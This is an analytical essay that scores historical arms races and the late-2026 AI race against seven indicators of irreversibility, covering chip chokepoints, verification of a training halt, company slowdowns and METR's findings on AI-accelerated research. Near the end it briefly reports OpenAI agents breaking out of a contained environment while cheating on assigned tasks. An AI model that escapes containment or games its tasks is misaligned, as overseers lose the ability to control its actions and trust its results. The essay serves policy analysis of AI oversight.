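The next table applies the indicators to four technologies, each at a date when people were warning about it. "Yes" means the evidence available then pointed to irreversibility, and "no" means it pointed away from it.

| Indicator | Spread of nuclear weapons, early 1965 | Human cloning, early 2003 | Solar geoengineering, 2018 | MIRVs, October 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
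| 1. Actors and chokepoints | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Detection of cheating | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Reconstitution time | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| 4. Rivals' response | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| 5. Cost of exit | No | No | No | Unclear |
| 6. Attempts to stop | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| 7. Need for human decisions | No | No | No | No |
| What happened next | Four more states with nuclear weapons today, and one that gave them up | No confirmed clone | No large-scale use so far | Both sides deployed them by 1974 |

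The scores are judgements, and a reader could fairly change several. I chose the indicators knowing how these cases turned out, so the table illustrates them but does not test them independently. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the indicators overlap and nobody knows how much weight each deserves.

In early 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation warned that a point of no return was approaching. The seven indicators would have given that warning little support. Every would-be nuclear state needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and most could give up the idea without losing much. Attempts at control had a mixed record, since a plan for international control of atomic energy had failed in the 1940s but the 1963 test ban was holding. Four of the indicators would have been unclear, too many to justify much confidence either way.

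The indicators fail worst on human cloning. Many laboratories had the skills, a clinic could hide a pregnancy, and the would-be cloners planned to move abroad if one country stopped them. Four of the seven indicators pointed to irreversibility, yet no confirmed clone followed. The indicators measure how hard it would be to stop people who want a technology, not how many people want it. Anyone using them should therefore first ask whether there is a race and what each side expects to gain.

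The first indicator would have been misleading for solar geoengineering in 2018, because Smith and Wagner made the same mistake as Stoll in their early estimate of how many countries could act. They counted general capacity and overlooked the scarce input, which in this case was the aircraft.

The MIRV column relies on an unusually good contemporary record. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives heard 15 witnesses in the summer of 1969, while 113 members backed resolutions for a freeze. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) has a section on the "point of no return", when either side had tested the weapon enough to trust it. Some people thought that point had already been reached. The subcommittee found "no firm evidence" that it had, but warned that the chance to prevent it was quickly disappearing.

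The subcommittee also took cheating seriously. The Soviet Union might test a MIRV while releasing only one warhead, launch from deep inside its territory, or use clouds of metal strips to hide the warheads from radar. A ban would therefore need extra rules on how each side launched its missiles. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, General Earle Wheeler agreed that the United States could detect full-range tests of the kind seen so far, but he was less sure about other methods.

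Only one indicator pointed to irreversibility, but the race continued. The readings may still have been right, because people may choose not to stop a race they could stop. But if Hyland's doubts about a ban were justified, the race was already closer to irreversible than the indicators suggested.

The same indicators would have looked much worse in 1975, when both sides had deployed missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) and neither could count the other's warheads. Moscow later accepted inspectors. The United States removed the extra warheads from its land-based missiles under a 2010 policy review, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Malmstrom completes final Minuteman III configuration*. An observer in 1975 might reasonably have called the race irreversible, so any such judgment should state the period it covers, such as the next five years.

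The seventh indicator is the same in every column. Work on bombs, clones, aircraft and missiles always needed people to keep approving it, so these cases cannot show what happens when a race no longer needs that approval.

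## The AI race in late 2026 measured against the indicators

AI already does some of the work of building its successors, which bombs, clones and missiles could never do. The seventh indicator, whether work would continue if the people in charge withdrew their approval, could therefore change during this race, though it has not yet. The other six indicators are mixed, and nobody has taken some of the most important measurements.

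### Few developers and one supply of chips

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all American, as the four leading developers. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

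Nearly all these developers depend on the same few suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its best production lines need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. This supply is more concentrated than the supply of enriched uranium, which counts against the race being irreversible.

How much the chokepoint restrains China depends on American export policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States has about ten times China's computing power, an advantage worth one to two years. The essay also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if China could buy advanced American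 chips directly. The Trump administration has loosened its controls on sales, so 31 is probably too high. China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking.

Chinese models are closer in capability to American ones than the difference in chips alone would suggest, probably because methods spread quickly. Some Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download and copy the weights, run the model and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot delete the copies. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

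Once a model's weights are published, its capabilities cannot be withdrawn, but this does not make the race irreversible. A published model does not improve by itself, and training a much stronger one still takes thousands of chips.

### What inspectors could see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how governments might verify a halt. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Both are open-weight models, so the coalition could forbid new models of that size but could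 not withdraw these two.

Inspectors could monitor large training runs fairly easily, because these need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. On-site inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

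Better algorithms would erode these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴-operation run in under three months. After a little over four years, a run small enough to need no approval could match it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

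The coalition would therefore ban some AI research too. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find violations. The research ban is the weakest part of the plan, because a new idea needs no power station and doesn't appear in a factory's sales records. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an approach to AI that used far fewer chips would also defeat most of the other checks.

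Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues accept that this risk exists, but think it is smaller than the risk of one to ten people at a private company controlling superintelligence. Only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon will find that comparison persuasive, because others would be accepting surveillance to prevent something they do not expect.

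None of these inspections exists today, so the second indicator is unclear. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but expected governments to want such facilities as they came to understand the stakes.

The third indicator, reconstitution time, looks worse. Because the plan would leave chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, a state that broke the agreement could start training almost at once. If a large training run took three months and inspectors noticed it after one, other governments would have two months to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might need a decade or more to resume training if the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, but they judged that too costly to propose.

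They also want governments to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people used the model, which takes more intrusive checks than controlling training. Even those checks might fail if the developer had published the model's weights. Publishing them would be a point of no return for one way of controlling AI, and outsiders could observe the date.

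### What rivals do when one slows

When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others will not exploit it.

Anthropic then took a first step alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It also adopted an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

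The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated the median delay such measures would cause to two milestones (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

| Wait before new models may help build the next | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
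|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, Amodei's proposed law | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects this is slightly too low, and all the figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, a delay can set a company back and still hardly slow the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway, and people outside the company cannot yet tell.

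Anthropic had been speeding up until then, including when Amodei made his call in September. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's staff finished their work at Anthropic on 29 October, before the delay, so their estimate is not evidence that the delay failed.

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, so it is too early to know whether competitors will match it. Another commenter wrote that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems in the autumn. One comment is weak evidence, and it describes a slowdown caused by OpenAI's own problems rather than a response to a rival's restraint. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, but this affects the company's finances more than its research.

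China's foreign ministry dismissed the September proposals, but its statement was about American motives, and it is harder to predict what Chinese companies would do. Astral Codex Ten describes their strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind the best American models, borrowing what works, and winning by putting AI into factories, drones and public services. If American companies slowed down, companies following this strategy would have less to copy and might slow down too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The fourth indicator depends on whether that company would then continue at the same speed, which is untested because the United States has never paused.

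### What stopping would cost

Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, and notes that AI companies' shares fell after Amodei's September essay. Martin thinks any decision that hurts these companies commercially would probably affect the whole American economy. Companies have borrowed part of the money for this spending, so a sudden stop would hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

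The loss of American output might be smaller than the spending suggests, because much of the money pays for chips made in Taiwan. American GDP fell by about 2 per cent in 2020, partly because of measures governments chose to slow the pandemic. Governments have therefore accepted losses of roughly this size before, but people were already dying then. A financial crisis, however, could make the damage much larger than the lost spending.

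How much disruption a halt would cause depends mainly on what it covers. Switching off existing models would immediately disrupt the work of everyone who relies on them, including businesses and armies. A halt to training stronger models, as Scher and colleagues propose, would leave existing models running. Data centres could still earn money from them, but investors would lose the growth they had paid for. Armies would keep their current systems and would mainly worry about whether their enemies' systems were still improving.

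On this indicator, a pause in training looks affordable, but a complete shutdown does not. A pause is becoming more expensive, though, because companies are borrowing against income that only future models can bring in.

### Attempts to slow down

The table shows what each of the main attempts so far asked participants to give up, and whether outsiders could check.

| Date | Attempt | What it asked participants to give up | Outside checks |
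|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter for a six-month pause | Six months of training stronger models | None arranged |
| June 2026 | US order on reviewing models before release | Up to 30 days, voluntarily | Government review |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter | Nothing yet | None yet |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No speed or capability | Audits |
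| September 2026 | US–China hotline for AI incidents | Nothing | None |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | At least six weeks on one training run, and two weeks' use of each new model | Evaluators inside the company |
| November 2026 | Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days' use of each much stronger model | Mandatory testing and evaluators |

The 2023 letter asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. But no government took part and nobody offered a way to verify a pause, so the letter would probably have failed even if the race could have been stopped.

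The June 2026 order is a little more revealing, because the government weakened it for fear of losing the race. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days to examine a model before release. PPC Land reports that the White House cut this to 30 days after industry objected. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled the signing of the earlier version, telling reporters he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead over China. The review met this resistance even though it was voluntary, but Trump did sign the weaker version.

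In *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down later. If governments built those tools, a future attempt to slow down would be a much better test of whether the race had become irreversible.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes an accord in which six companies promise internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories were the main American developers (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) and their most important supplier, the chip-maker Nvidia. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?* points out that the accord creates no legally binding rules, although Open Magazine's *Super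 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the companies agreed to press ahead, keeping the accord would not show whether anyone could stop.

The hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed, limits nothing either. The Moscow–Washington hotline of June 1963 also imposed no limits, but the two governments agreed on a partial test ban within weeks of setting it up. A similar agreement with China looks unlikely for now. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down wider cooperation despite progress at his summit with Xi.

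Only Anthropic's measures involve a definite sacrifice by someone able to race. The sacrifice is small and limited to one company, and it has not failed. Nobody has seriously tried to stop the AI race, so the sixth indicator has no useful reading.

### How much of the work AI does

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on the seventh indicator. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured speed with an index that combines many benchmark scores, comparing the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with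 a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

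METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This is a problem for verification, because inspectors who measured only the size of training runs would have missed the cause.

AI speeds up AI research but cannot yet do it alone. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. However, researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on a short run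 of data from one company, so the dates could easily be wrong.

For now, the work would stop if the heads of the leading companies ordered a halt. OpenAI's agents showed that AI systems can do things nobody approved when they broke out of a contained environment, but they were cheating on tasks that people had set them, not training a successor.

### Irreversible, reversible or closing

| Indicator | Does it point to irreversibility in December 2026? |
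|---|---|
| 1. Actors and chokepoints | No, except for weights already published |
| 2. Detection of cheating | Unclear |
| 3. Reconstitution time | Yes, while the chips remain in place |
| 4. Rivals' response | Unclear |
| 5. Cost of exit | No for a pause in training, yes for a shutdown |
| 6. Attempts to stop | Unclear |
| 7. Need for human decisions | No |

The best case that the race is already irreversible rests on what its participants want, which can change quickly. A race is irreversible if nobody who could stop it will accept the losses, and the American president has refused even mild measures that might cost the country its lead. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating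 the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Yet Amodei, who called a substantial slowdown untenable in January, called it necessary in September.

One argument that the race is still reversible is that a handful of companies lead it, nearly all of them use chips from one manufacturer, a pause would probably cost no more than governments have accepted before, and people still have to approve each training run. Two governments could stop most of it, but they may not choose to. The United States and the Soviet Union had the means to ban MIRVs in 1969 and did not.

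The third possibility is that they can stop the race now but will not be able to for long. Each year, reaching the same capability takes about a third as many operations as the year before, more chips end up where nobody tracks them, companies borrow more, and AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their plan would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that delay could undermine it. A similar warning in 1965 about the spread of nuclear weapons helped bring about a treaty, and it remained possible to limit the spread for decades. But when people gave such a warning about MIRVs in 1969, they were right, and within a few years it was too late to stop them. AI looks more like MIRVs in one respect, since verification gets harder as testing and development continue.

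Lifland and Amodei disagree about what to do with the remaining time. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, chiefly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, and he thinks careful development can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that America was serious, and then negotiate. The draft by Scher and colleagues is one of the deals he suggests. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

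Much of the disagreement is about what a pause has to achieve to count as feasible. Amodei's objection is strongest against a long pause by one side, whereas Lifland proposes a short one that ends if the other side does not respond. Amodei puts the US lead at 6 to 12 months, so a three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of it if Chinese companies continued at full speed. That is a considerable loss, but the United States would keep its advantage in chips and would learn how China responds sooner than under Amodei's plan.

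### The missing readings

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could help other AI developers. The public can still check METR's benchmark estimates, but not the main grounds for its conclusions about risk. No outsider has published a comparably deep assessment of OpenAI, Google, xAI or any Chinese company, so nobody can say whether the whole field has accelerated or mainly Anthropic.

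Even a company's own warning thresholds can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and the reviewers it invited can disagree about whether it has crossed its own threshold, two hostile governments would need a much clearer one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

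Governments could fill the other gaps by running tests. They could hide a cluster of chips and see how long inspectors took to find it, as Allison and Herzog's work on secret nuclear projects would suggest. They could order a laboratory to halt for a week and record what kept running and what losses the halt caused. Washington could also propose a specific limit to Beijing, with inspections on both sides, and see how Beijing responded.
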